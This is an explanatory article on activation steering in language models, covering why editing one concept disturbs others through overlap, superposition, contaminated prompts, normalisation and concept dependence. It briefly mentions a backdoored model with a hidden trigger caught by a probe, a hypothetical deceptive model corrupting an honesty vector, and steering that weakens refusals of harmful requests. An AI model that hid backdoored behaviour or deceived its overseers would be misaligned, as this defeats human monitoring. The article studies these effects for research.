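# Why changing one concept in a language model's residual stream disturbs others, and what is known about how information is encoded there

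## The residual stream and what it means to edit a concept in it

Steering changes how a large language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, a researcher alters some of the numbers it is computing, usually to strengthen or weaken one concept. A concept here is any property a person can name, such as "is written in French" or "is polite". Steering often works, but it rarely changes only the intended concept. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on such methods and gives the example of a model that refused fewer harmful requests after researchers steered it towards happiness. Explaining this side effect requires knowing where the model represents both happiness and refusal.

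### A running sum

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that this task rewards the model for learning many distinctions. If telling a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge from one about the Brooklyn Bridge makes the next token easier to predict, training pushes the model to draw that distinction. Such distinctions are the model's features, units of information that may or may not match a concept people have a name for.

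Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position in the text. The vector starts as an embedding, which the model looks up for the token, and then passes through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

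Two kinds of component process the vectors in the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for its own position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from the vectors there, and adds the result to the vector at its own position. The many heads in each layer run in parallel without affecting one another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it will add. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

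Both kinds of component add to the stream and never overwrite it. If hₙ is the vector at some position after layer n, then

hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + aₙ + mₙ

where aₙ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and mₙ is the output of its MLP. The heads compute from hₙ₋₁, and the MLP computes from hₙ₋₁ + aₙ, so it already has the heads' contribution to work with. Applying the rule again to hₙ₋₁, then to hₙ₋₂, and so on down to the embedding h₀ gives

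hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

The residual stream vector at one layer is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote at that position. In a model with 32 heads per layer, the vector after layer 20 is a sum of 661 vectors: the embedding, 640 head outputs and 20 MLP outputs. The sum alone is not enough to recover the individual vectors.

A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by reading in a piece of information and writing out its negative. They expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret because so many neurons share it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are 100 neurons per dimension before that point and another 100 after it.

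The formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before a component reads the stream. Barez and colleagues note that, for a fixed input, most of this operation can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights, leaving a single scaling factor. Leaving out normalisation is harmless when describing how the sum builds up, but less so for a large edit, because the scaling factor depends on the whole vector, and adding a large vector shrinks everything else in the stream.

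### Finding a direction and editing along it

Rotating the whole residual stream space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change anything the model does, so no single coordinate has a special status. Researchers therefore look for concepts as directions in the space rather than as individual coordinates.

The simplest way to find one begins with contrasting prompts. For "is written in French", a researcher might take a few hundred French sentences together with their English translations and run them all through the model. The researcher records the residual vector at a chosen layer and token position (often the last token), and subtracts the average for English from the average for French:

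v = mean(h for French) − mean(h for English).

Anything else that differs on average between the two sets of prompts also ends up in v, so Wehner and colleagues prefer pairs that come from the same example, which hold more of the other factors fixed. For behaviours, the prompts often pose a question with two answers marked A and B. The experimenter has to shuffle which letter goes with which answer, or v will partly be a direction for the letter A. Experimenters usually choose the layer and token position by trial. Barez and colleagues describe how Arditi and co-workers searched over both to find the vector that best turned a model towards or away from refusing requests.

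The other standard tool is a probe, a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts from the residual vector h whether the concept is present. A linear probe computes w·h + b, with w and b fitted to labelled examples, and w is then used as the concept's direction. This direction can differ from the difference in means. Because the probe is fitted to separate the classes, it can give little weight to a large average difference that also varies a lot within each class, while the difference in means includes it in full. Also, w is a direction for reading the concept from the stream, and the model may write the concept along a different one.

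With a direction in hand, there are two basic edits. Steering by addition replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where the number α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Projecting the direction out replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which subtracts exactly the part of h that lies along w and leaves the part perpendicular to it. Afterwards w·h′ is zero whatever the input was, so a probe that uses w can no longer tell French from English. Addition shifts every input by the same amount, whether or not it had anything to do with French. Projection shifts each input by as much as it had along w, and inputs with nothing there stay as they were.

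### How far an edit reaches

A component "reads" the stream by multiplying the vector by its own fixed matrix R. Steering changes the result from Rh to Rh + αRv, so every later component receives an extra term unless its matrix sends v to zero. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. In a 32-layer model with 32 heads per layer, an edit after layer 15 reaches 561 later heads and MLPs, and then the unembedding. Attention heads at later positions also read the edited position, so the change spreads forward through the text.

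Editing one component's output and leaving the rest of the layer alone might reduce side effects. Some of the methods in Wehner and colleagues' survey try this by intervening only on the attention heads from which a probe can accurately predict the concept. Adding a constant αv to an MLP's output is no narrower than adding αv to the residual stream just after that MLP, because the sum is the same. Projecting the French direction out of one head's output is narrower, because it removes only what that head wrote about French and leaves the contributions of the embedding and the other heads. An edit inside a head, before its output matrix, is also limited to the small subspace the head can write to, which often has 64 or 128 dimensions. In each case, all the later components still receive the altered sum.

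Editing a single connection goes further. Because the stream is a sum and reading it is linear (normalisation aside), the input to any component splits up as

Rh = Rh₀ + Ra₁ + Rm₁ + Ra₂ + …

and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) stresses that the split is exact, with every term belonging to an identifiable writer. A researcher can therefore change one term for one reader. The MLP in layer 20 might receive an altered version of what a head in layer 12 wrote, while every other component receives the original. The altered version is usually the value that the same head produced on a different input, a substitution called activation patching. Experiments of this kind look for circuits, the subsets of components and connections that account for a particular behaviour. They cost far more effort than adding a vector to a layer, since the number of connections grows roughly with the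 square of the number of components.

### Four different questions

Suppose a probe at layer 10 tells French from English almost perfectly, and adding the vector v at that layer makes the model answer in French. How the model represents French involves four separate questions, and these two results only partly answer each of them.

A probe shows whether a concept can be read at the probe's own layer and token position. This takes little compute, and sometimes it is all that is needed. Barez and colleagues recount how MacDiarmid and co-workers built a detector for a model with a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. The detector used the direction given by the difference in mean activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC (a standard score for detectors) of over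 99%, though nobody knew the mechanism behind the misbehavior. MacDiarmid and co-workers suspected that the two kinds of input lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the detector's accuracy is a poor guide to how the model stores the information.

It is harder to determine how the model encodes the concept. French might lie along one direction, along several that do the same job, or on a curve. Wehner and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle. Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that finding a direction that controls refusal does not show that it is the only or the complete representation, since other causal structures may remain unfound.

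The effect of an edit also depends on how the model combines the concept with other information. To choose "vous" over "tu" in a polite French letter, a model needs both "French" and "polite". It might represent these as separate directions that a later MLP combines. It might also have a separate feature for formal French, which neither a French vector nor a politeness vector would capture properly. A probe for either concept could score equally well in both cases, but editing that concept would have different effects.

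The last question is which later computation uses the concept. A representation can hold information left over from an earlier step that no later computation uses, and a probe will still detect it. Only an intervention can show that the model uses it. Even a successful intervention is weaker evidence than it seems, because a steering vector can shift several features together or produce the wanted output by an unintended route. Success is also poor evidence of where the concept is encoded. Wehner and colleagues report Wang and Veitch's finding that edits optimised at randomly chosen places in a model were also very effective.

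### Six strengths of claim

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a feature into six levels according to the evidence each one needs. It also uses "is written in French" as an example of a feature, and this example illustrates the scale well.

| Level | What a researcher claims about "is written in French" |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder that sees h predicts whether the text is French better than a stated predictor that does not see h. |
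| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type, for instance a linear one, recovers the feature's value to within a stated error. |
| 3. Identification | An analysis of recorded activations recovers the model's own direction for French, apart from its sign and length. |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing h with a reconstruction built from the estimated features, French among them, leaves the model's later behaviour intact. |
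| 5. Causal deployment | Strengthening or removing the French feature changes the output, and does so by the route the researcher claims. |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account of the feature predicts what happens, inside the model and in its output, under changes that nobody used in building the account. |

The error in level 2 has an exact definition. If f is the feature's true value and f̂ the decoder's estimate, the score is

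R² = 1 − E[(f − f̂)²] / Var(f)

so that 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Level 2 asks for a score of at least 1 − ε, with the tolerance ε fixed in advance. The type of decoder matters, because a feature can be out of reach for every linear decoder and still be easy for a nonlinear one. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore no proof that the feature is absent.

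Shi and colleagues do not claim that reaching one level implies reaching the ones below it. A decoder can reach level 2 without level 3 if it recovers a feature's value but the data do not determine which direction the model uses. A reconstruction can reach level 4 without level 6 if it preserves the model's behaviour through a different computation. Steering experiments usually establish the first half of level 5, that the output changes, but do not test how the edit causes that change.

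In 2024, Templeton and co-workers at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the feature became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was really there. This is good evidence that the feature tracks the bridge. The experimenters then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. Before the edit, the model had answered that it was an AI and had no physical form, but now it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature influences the model's output and doesn't merely correlate with the bridge, and the evidence supports them. But the question had nothing to do with bridges, so at that strength the edit also changed what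 the model said about itself, and the experiment does not show how.

### Imprecise edits and no answer key

Wehner and colleagues write that steering would ideally change one concept and leave unrelated ones alone, but in practice it is difficult to isolate a concept at all. Besides the happiness case, they cite work in which steering a model away from harmfulness made it less helpful, and other work in which steering its awareness of gender could increase its bias about age. This happens partly because some concepts tend to occur together in the prompts, so the vector for one picks up the other, and partly because of superposition, in which the stream stores more features than it has dimensions.

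Editing a concept can be very imprecise even in a domain as orderly as mathematics. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes steering two language models along the vectors of mathematical concepts while the models continued texts about narrower concepts that fall under the steered ones. The unsteered model then processed each continuation, giving a score for each of 136 concepts. On average, the steered concept's score moved much more than those of unrelated concepts, but when all 136 were ranked by how far they moved, its median rank was only 17th to 48th.

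Such errors are hard to correct because there is no ground truth for where and how a model represents a concept. Researchers can check a candidate direction for honesty only through indirect signs, such as probe accuracy or a change in the output, and these can mislead. Wehner and colleagues give the example of a model that is trying to deceive. When told to be honest, it might activate a representation of "the human wants me to be honest" instead of "I will be honest", and the contrast prompts would then yield a vector for the wrong concept. Failing to find a working direction also does not prove that the concept has no linear representation, because the search may have been flawed.

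A successful edit can be just as hard to interpret. The survey cites one study that found 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each steered a model towards writing code, and another that found 200 independent vectors for a request being harmless. Wehner and colleagues leave open whether the search methods or their assumptions about geometry produced so many vectors, or whether a model really represents some concepts in many ways at once.

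## Four reasons an edit to one concept can change another

When steering towards happiness makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, there are at least four possible explanations. The direction for happiness may overlap with the vector that later components use to detect harm. The happy prompts used to compute the steering vector may have been more harmless than the sad ones, so that the vector partly represents harmlessness. The added vector may be so large that it obscures the evidence of harm. Or the model may treat a cheerful conversation as evidence that the request is benign, in which case the drop in refusals is a correct consequence of the edit. The remedy depends on the explanation, and in the last case none may be needed.

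Overlap and contamination are easiest to derive under the linear representation hypothesis, which treats an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction along which the model writes feature 1, and f₁ is how strongly that feature is present. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three claims about what it means for a concept to be represented linearly. The first is that the same direction separates all pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. Side effects are failures of the third claim, and they can occur even when the first two hold.

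### Overlap between an edit and a readout

A probe or a later component reads concept 2 by taking the dot product of h with some vector r₂, its readout. Adding αv to h changes the result by

α(r₂ · v)

whatever the input was. Suppose the model writes two concepts along w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. A component that reads concept 2 along w₂ itself gets

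w₂ · h = 0.6f₁ + f₂

so adding αw₁ raises its reading of concept 2 by 0.6α. A component with the readout (0, 1.25) gets exactly f₂, because (0, 1.25) · w₁ = 0 and (0, 1.25) · w₂ = 1. For this component the same edit has no side effect at all, although the two directions overlap as much as before.

The better readout uses a longer vector, so it amplifies any noise in that vector's direction by a factor of 1.25. For two directions with cosine c, the factor is 1/√(1 − c²), which is about 7 when c is 0.99.

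Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make the same point with features for "cat" and "happy". Changing one feature barely affects the reading of the other only if the first feature's direction is nearly orthogonal to the second's readout. In an extreme construction, they add one long vector to every feature direction and another long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout. All the directions then point almost the same way, and so do all the readouts, yet each feature can still be read accurately. This is impossible if every direction and readout has a length close to 1, because each readout then has to lie close to its own feature's direction, and the directions of different features have to be nearly orthogonal.

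The formula also implies that in a stream with m dimensions, an experimenter can usually find a vector v that changes one concept and is exactly orthogonal to the readouts of up to m − 1 others. Methods for minimising unintended changes to other concepts rely on this. But they require known readouts, and if the other concepts' readouts span the whole space, any nonzero edit will change at least one of those concepts.

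### What a cosine can and cannot show

The cosine between two concept vectors can mislead us about side effects, though people commonly expect few when it is small. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain why in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose we replace each activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjust the later weights to compensate. A steering vector v becomes Av, and a readout vector r becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀr. Their dot product stays the same, so every edit has the same effect as before, but the cosine between two steering vectors generally changes.

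In the two-concept example, let A have the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The two directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine drops from 0.6 to 0. The component that used to read concept 2 along (0.6, 0.8) now reads it along (0.6, 1). It still picks up 0.6 of an edit to concept 1, so the side effect is as large as before.

In a real transformer, normalisation rules out most such rewritings of the residual stream, because normalisation depends on the vector's length. Rotations remain possible, but they preserve cosines, so a cosine in the residual stream is at least well defined. A cosine between vectors inside an attention head often isn't well defined. Yao and colleagues show that the matrices producing a head's queries and keys, the vectors it compares to set its attention weights, can absorb an arbitrary invertible matrix without changing the model's output. Rotary position encoding,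 which many current models use, reduces this freedom, but Yao and colleagues reach the same conclusion for models that use it.

Park, Choe and Veitch tried to find a way of measuring angles that does reflect meaning. They studied the end of the network, where a word's score is the dot product of the final activation and that word's unembedding vector. Here too, an invertible matrix can change all the vectors without changing any probability, so training does not determine how to measure angles. They proposed choosing a measure that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. Language and gender can, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot, because one word cannot be translated both ways at once.

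They assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, such separable concepts are statistically independent. From this they derived a family of inner products and chose its simplest member,

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ C⁻¹ y

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. They had no principle for preferring this member to the others. It yields a steering vector for each concept, C⁻¹ times the average difference between word pairs. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, most pairs among 27 concepts came out nearly orthogonal. After "Long live the", the gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" and left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged.

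This last result is weaker than it looks because, at the final layer, the log odds of two words are a dot product. The effect of the gender vector on "King" against "king" is therefore α times the inner product between the gender vector and the capitalisation difference. This makes the steering test equivalent to the finding that the two are orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Park and colleagues also did not examine the intermediate layers, where most steering takes place.

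### More features than dimensions

The example has clean readouts because its two directions fit into two dimensions. If a stream holds d features in m dimensions and d is larger than m, no set of linear readouts can separate them all. The numbers rᵢ · wⱼ form a d × d matrix. For perfect readouts, this would be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank d. But the matrix is the product of a d × m matrix of readouts and an m × d matrix of directions, so its rank is at most m. Some readouts must therefore pick up other features or fail to register their own at full strength.

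The same argument gives the minimum amount of overlap. Suppose every readout does register its own feature at full strength, so that the diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to d. In a matrix of rank at most m, the sum of all squared entries is at least the square of the diagonal sum divided by m, here d²/m. The diagonal accounts for d of this, and what remains is interference:

sum of (rᵢ · wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

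When the directions have length 1 and serve as their own readouts, this is the bound that Shi and colleagues give for total squared overlap. Dividing by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs gives the average squared overlap, and the largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of the average. This is the Welch bound:

largest |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is about 0.015. Evenly spread directions have overlaps of about this size, and random ones have slightly larger overlaps. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives √(1/m) as the typical overlap in m dimensions, which here is 1/64, or about 0.016. If an edit strengthens one feature by α, the reading of each other feature moves by only about 0.015α. But the feature's squared overlaps with the 99,999 others sum to about 23, so the root of the summed squares of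 these changes is about 4.8 times the intended change.

Features interfere with each other in the same way when nobody edits anything. If 100 other features are present at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, they disturb the reading of an absent feature by about 0.15. If every other feature were present, the disturbance would be about 4.8, far more than the signal the absent feature would give if it were present. Superposition therefore works only because most features are absent from most texts.

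Separately chosen readouts can reduce the total error without improving the ratio of signal to interference. For features that vary independently and equally, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readouts reduce the total squared error from d(d − m)/m to d − m, here by a factor of 24. But when the directions are evenly spread, the best readout for each feature is its own direction multiplied by m/d, here 0.04, which shrinks the signal and the interference equally.

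Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a model needs to store d features if only k are present at a time. To keep the total disturbance below ε, it is enough to keep each overlap below ε/k, and random directions achieve this in about k² log d dimensions. Because this requirement grows with only the logarithm of d, the number of features a model can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number that can be present together grows much more slowly.

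They also proved that linear readouts cannot work with many fewer dimensions. If there are too few, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. A counting theorem about graphs then implies that some readout picks up at least 2k other features, at least k of which push it in the same direction. A nonlinear procedure that searches for the fewest features that explain the activation needs only about k log(d/k) dimensions. Adding a bias and a simple activation function to each readout does not reduce the number of dimensions by a comparable amount in the worst case.

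All these figures are for features spread as evenly as possible, and a trained model may arrange them differently. Shi and colleagues report toy models in which features that often occur together form clusters, while features that rarely do can point in opposite directions with little interference. If a trained model does the same, the overlap between two closely related concepts could be far above 0.015, and steering one could noticeably change the other.

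### When a threshold removes interference

Simple nonlinear readouts can still help a great deal on typical inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this with small networks that had to compress a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

With two dimensions and five features that were always present, the network stored only the two most important features. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never stored more features than it had dimensions.

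Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, using directions of length 1 at 120° to one another, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. The stored vector h is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, and the reading for a feature is the dot product of h with its direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns them into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU returns both features at half their true strength. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and h is zero, the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can recover the features.

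Steering in this toy model has side effects that depend on the input. Adding w₁ to an empty input gives readings of 1, 0 and 0 after the ReLU, with no side effects. Adding it to an input that already contains feature 2 gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding 2w₁ erases feature 2. Subtracting w₁ from an empty input turns on both of the other features at strength 0.5, because their directions partly oppose w₁. A test that uses only inputs without the affected concept, or only positive steering, would miss some of these effects.

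The ReLU alone does not remove positive overlap. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so a feature at full strength also produces an output of 0.31 for each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 reduces those outputs to zero, but it also lowers the feature's own output from 1 to 0.69.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Even in toy models, the outcome depends on the assumptions. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), all features are equally important, but under some conditions the network still represents only some of them, and those overlap. It drops the rest, so steering cannot strengthen them.

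### A vector contaminated by its prompts

A steering vector can also change concept B because part of it is a vector for B. Suppose an experimenter builds a vector for concept A from positive prompts that all contain A and negative prompts that all lack it. Concept B happens to occur in 80% of the positive prompts and 30% of the negative ones. If the model writes the concepts along w_A and w_B, each with strength 1 when present, and nothing else differs on average, then

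v = (w_A + 0.8w_B) − 0.3w_B = w_A + 0.5w_B.

Adding one unit of A with v also adds half a unit of B, even if w_A and w_B are exactly orthogonal and each has a perfect readout. The cosine between v and w_A is 0.89, so v would look like an excellent estimate of the true direction if w_A were known.

Projecting out this vector also disturbs B. If an input contains B but not A, so that h = w_B, removing the part along v leaves −0.4w_A + 0.8w_B, which weakens B and pushes A below zero. An input with only A becomes 0.2w_A − 0.4w_B, so the edit leaves some of A and pushes B below zero.

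Balancing prevents a systematic difference in B, but chance differences remain. Suppose 10,000 other features each occur independently in 1% of prompts, and the experimenter uses 200 positive and 200 negative prompts. Each feature's frequency typically differs by only 0.01 between the two sets, but together these differences add up to a random vector about as long as w_A, which puts v roughly 45° away from the true direction. Matched pairs reduce this error too, because most of the chance differences cancel.

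Training a probe on the same prompts may not solve the problem. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to use gender as evidence. Their word pairs avoid this because each pair is meant to differ in only one concept.

Two concepts can also become correlated without occurring together in the prompts. Wehner and colleagues point out that the model may activate both concepts' representations at the same time, or that the method that scores outputs may rate both concepts highly. In 2025 they called such correlations a plausible cause of poor steering, but said there was no empirical evidence for this yet.

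Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) provide some evidence in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They generated artificial activations with a known feature direction and a random handful of active noise features. Only the target feature differed systematically between the two classes, so any contamination came from chance. For each data set, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference in means divided by the spread within the classes. This ratio correlated strongly with how well the difference in means matched the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91), but had no detectable relation to the largest overlap between feature directions (−0.01).

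In six real models and 38 data sets, the same ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering moved the target behaviour. A badly estimated direction therefore seems to hinder the intended effect more than overlap does. The real-model experiments measured only the target behaviour, so they don't show whether poor estimation or overlap causes more side effects.

### Nonlinear processing after the edit

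Even a clean vector that no other readout picks up can have side effects, because later components do more than take dot products. Most current models apply RMS normalisation before each attention and MLP block. *Angular Steering* (2025) gives the formula

h̄ = g ⊙ h / RMS(h),  RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_m²) / m)

where h₁ to h_m are now the coordinates of h, and g contains a learned scaling factor for each of them. Suppose v is as long as h and orthogonal to it, and also orthogonal to some readout r once r includes the scaling factors. Adding v leaves r · h unchanged but makes the whole vector √2 times as long. After normalisation, the component therefore receives 1/√2, or 0.71, of the value it would have received without the edit. The same happens to every other readout orthogonal to v, so a large edit weakens every unrelated concept at once.

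If the added vector is s times as long as h, the factor is 1/√(1 + s²). It is 0.995 for s = 0.1, 0.89 for s = 0.5 and 0.45 for s = 2, which is one reason weak steering tends to be safer. Projecting out a direction strengthens everything else instead, by a factor of 1.41 if that direction accounts for half of the squared length.

Shrinking the edited vector back to its original length doesn't restore the other concepts, because the next normalisation produces the same result either way. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared ordinary addition with a version that restores the original length, and the two behaved very similarly at all steering strengths. Addition increased the length only mildly under weak and moderate steering, and more under strong steering. The other concepts weaken because the vector's angle changes. *Angular Steering*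 points out that adding a vector amounts to a rotation once the length is fixed. In the example the rotation is 45°, which reduces the other concepts to cos 45°, or about 0.71, of their original strength.

Normalisation can also weaken the edit itself. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that vectors at layers 23 and 24 worked worse than those at neighbouring layers. A vector inserted just after the first normalisation of layer 25 performed about as well as one trained for layer 25, so the effect was lost at this normalisation step. LayerNorm, an older method, removes some edits entirely. It first subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each of them (*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, 2024), so adding the same number to every coordinate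 doesn't change the next block's normalised input.

MLP neurons add thresholds. Imagine a neuron that detects formal French by computing

ReLU(French + polite − 1.5)

where each concept has the value 0 or 1 in ordinary text. It outputs 0.5 for polite French and zero otherwise. Now take a rude French text and strengthen "French". Adding 0.5 changes nothing, but adding 1 makes the neuron output 0.5, exactly as if the text were polite, and the model may start writing "vous". The vector for French contains no politeness and has no overlap with it. The side effect comes from a neuron that reads both concepts and never encountered a French value of 2 in training.

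An attention head's weights sum to 1, so increasing the weight on one position reduces the weight on others. If a head gives two positions equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5. If an edit raises one score by 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. The head then copies much less information from the other position, whatever that information is about.

Large edits also create activations unlike any that occurred in training, so training did not ensure that later components would respond to them sensibly. Wehner and colleagues cite a study in which steering shifted the distribution of activations only slightly, but they warn that the shift could become harmful at high strengths or when several concepts are steered at once.

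### Concepts that depend on each other

Sometimes B should change when A is edited, because a later layer computes B from A. Suppose an MLP in layer 20 reads concept A and adds 0.8f_A w_B to the stream, because A is good evidence for B. Strengthening A by α in layer 10 leaves B unchanged until layer 20 and then raises it by 0.8α. The edit has worked, and B has changed as it normally does when A is stronger. Cancelling the change in B would leave the model in a state that ordinary text rarely or never produces.

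For example, German capitalises all nouns and English only proper ones, so steering a model from English to German should change how it uses capitals. Park and colleagues found that capitalisation was not orthogonal to most of their language pairs. The exception was French and Spanish. The researchers suggest this is because the two languages have similar capitalisation rules.

Other concepts depend on each other by definition. If steering raises the probability that the next word is French from 10% to 80%, the probability of all other languages together has to fall from 90% to 20%. Between a category and its members, the dependence runs in one direction. Strengthening "dog" should also strengthen "animal", but strengthening "animal" need not favour dogs over cats. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the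 earlier theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being about an animal.

A dependence between concepts can be unwelcome even when the model has really learned it. If a model has learned to infer "man" from "engineer", an edit to the profession will also change the gender, because the model makes the same inference it makes on ordinary text. Someone who wants to reduce bias would want to remove that inference, and a cleaner vector for "engineer" would not do that.

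### Telling the causes apart

Different experiments distinguish these causes. The table gives the result to expect if A is the edited concept and only one cause is at work.

| Experiment | Overlap | Contaminated vector | Nonlinear processing | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read B with a linear readout just after the edit | B changes | B changes | No change yet | No change yet |
| Rebuild the vector from prompts balanced for B | Effect stays | Effect disappears | Effect stays | Effect stays |
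| Double the strength α | Change in B's readout doubles | Change in B's readout doubles | Effect may jump, level off or reverse | Effect follows the model's normal computation |
| Add a random vector of the same length | Effect mostly disappears | Effect mostly disappears | Weakening through normalisation stays | Effect mostly disappears |
| Change A by rewriting the text | B's readout shifts as it did under the edit | B stays the same | B stays the same if the change is ordinary in size | B changes |

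The choice of readout matters most when concept directions overlap. In the two-dimensional example, a probe along (0.6, 0.8) would show a side effect on concept 2 even if every component of the model read concept 2 with (0, 1.25) and nothing downstream changed.

Overlap can also make an edit to A change B while an edit to B leaves A alone, so this asymmetry does not show that B depends on A. Suppose the model reads concept 1 along (1, −0.75) and concept 2 along (0.6, 0.8), and that the edits add α(1, 0) for concept 1 and α(0.6, 0.8) for concept 2. Editing concept 1 then moves the reading of concept 2 by 0.6α, but editing concept 2 does not move the reading of concept 1, because (1, −0.75) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0. Activation patching is a better test of dependence. Holding the output of the MLP that computes B from A at its unedited value removes a side effect due to dependence but not one due to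 overlap.

Several causes can act together. If w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0.6, 0.8), the two directions overlap. When an edit adds the contaminated vector w_A + 0.5w_B, a component that reads B along w_B picks up 0.6 from the overlap and 0.5 from the contamination, a total of 1.1. Balancing the prompts would remove the 0.5, which is less than half of the side effect, and an experimenter who tried only that might wrongly conclude that the prompts had not been part of the problem.

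## Experiments that measure what else changes under steering

Overlap, contaminated prompts, nonlinear processing and real dependence can all produce side effects, but only experiments can show how many side effects an ordinary steering vector has and how large they are. Wehner and colleagues listed precise control of single concepts and little loss of general ability among the advantages of steering. Researchers who scored many behaviours at once found that moderate edits mostly preserve general ability but seldom give precise control.

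Researchers can find only the side effects they test for. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes general abilities, such as writing fluently and doing well on benchmarks, from properties closely related to the steered one. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Fewer evaluations have tested these related properties than general abilities, and fewer still have checked whether the properties are preserved when the kind of input changes.

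### Early measurements on benchmarks

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the side effects of steering. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet along each of 29 features that concerned social bias or political ideology, and gave it multiple-choice tests of knowledge, bias and political opinion. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Steering strengths ranged from −20 to 20, in the researchers' own units. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly changed for any feature between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range.

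Even inside the safe range, side effects could be larger than the intended effects. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration itself increased them by only 3.9%. The texts that activated these features did not predict the side effects. The abortion feature, for example, did not appear to respond to texts about immigration. The researchers concluded that a feature's label describes what activates it, which may not match its effect on the output. Their estimates were noisy because they sampled only ten answers per question.

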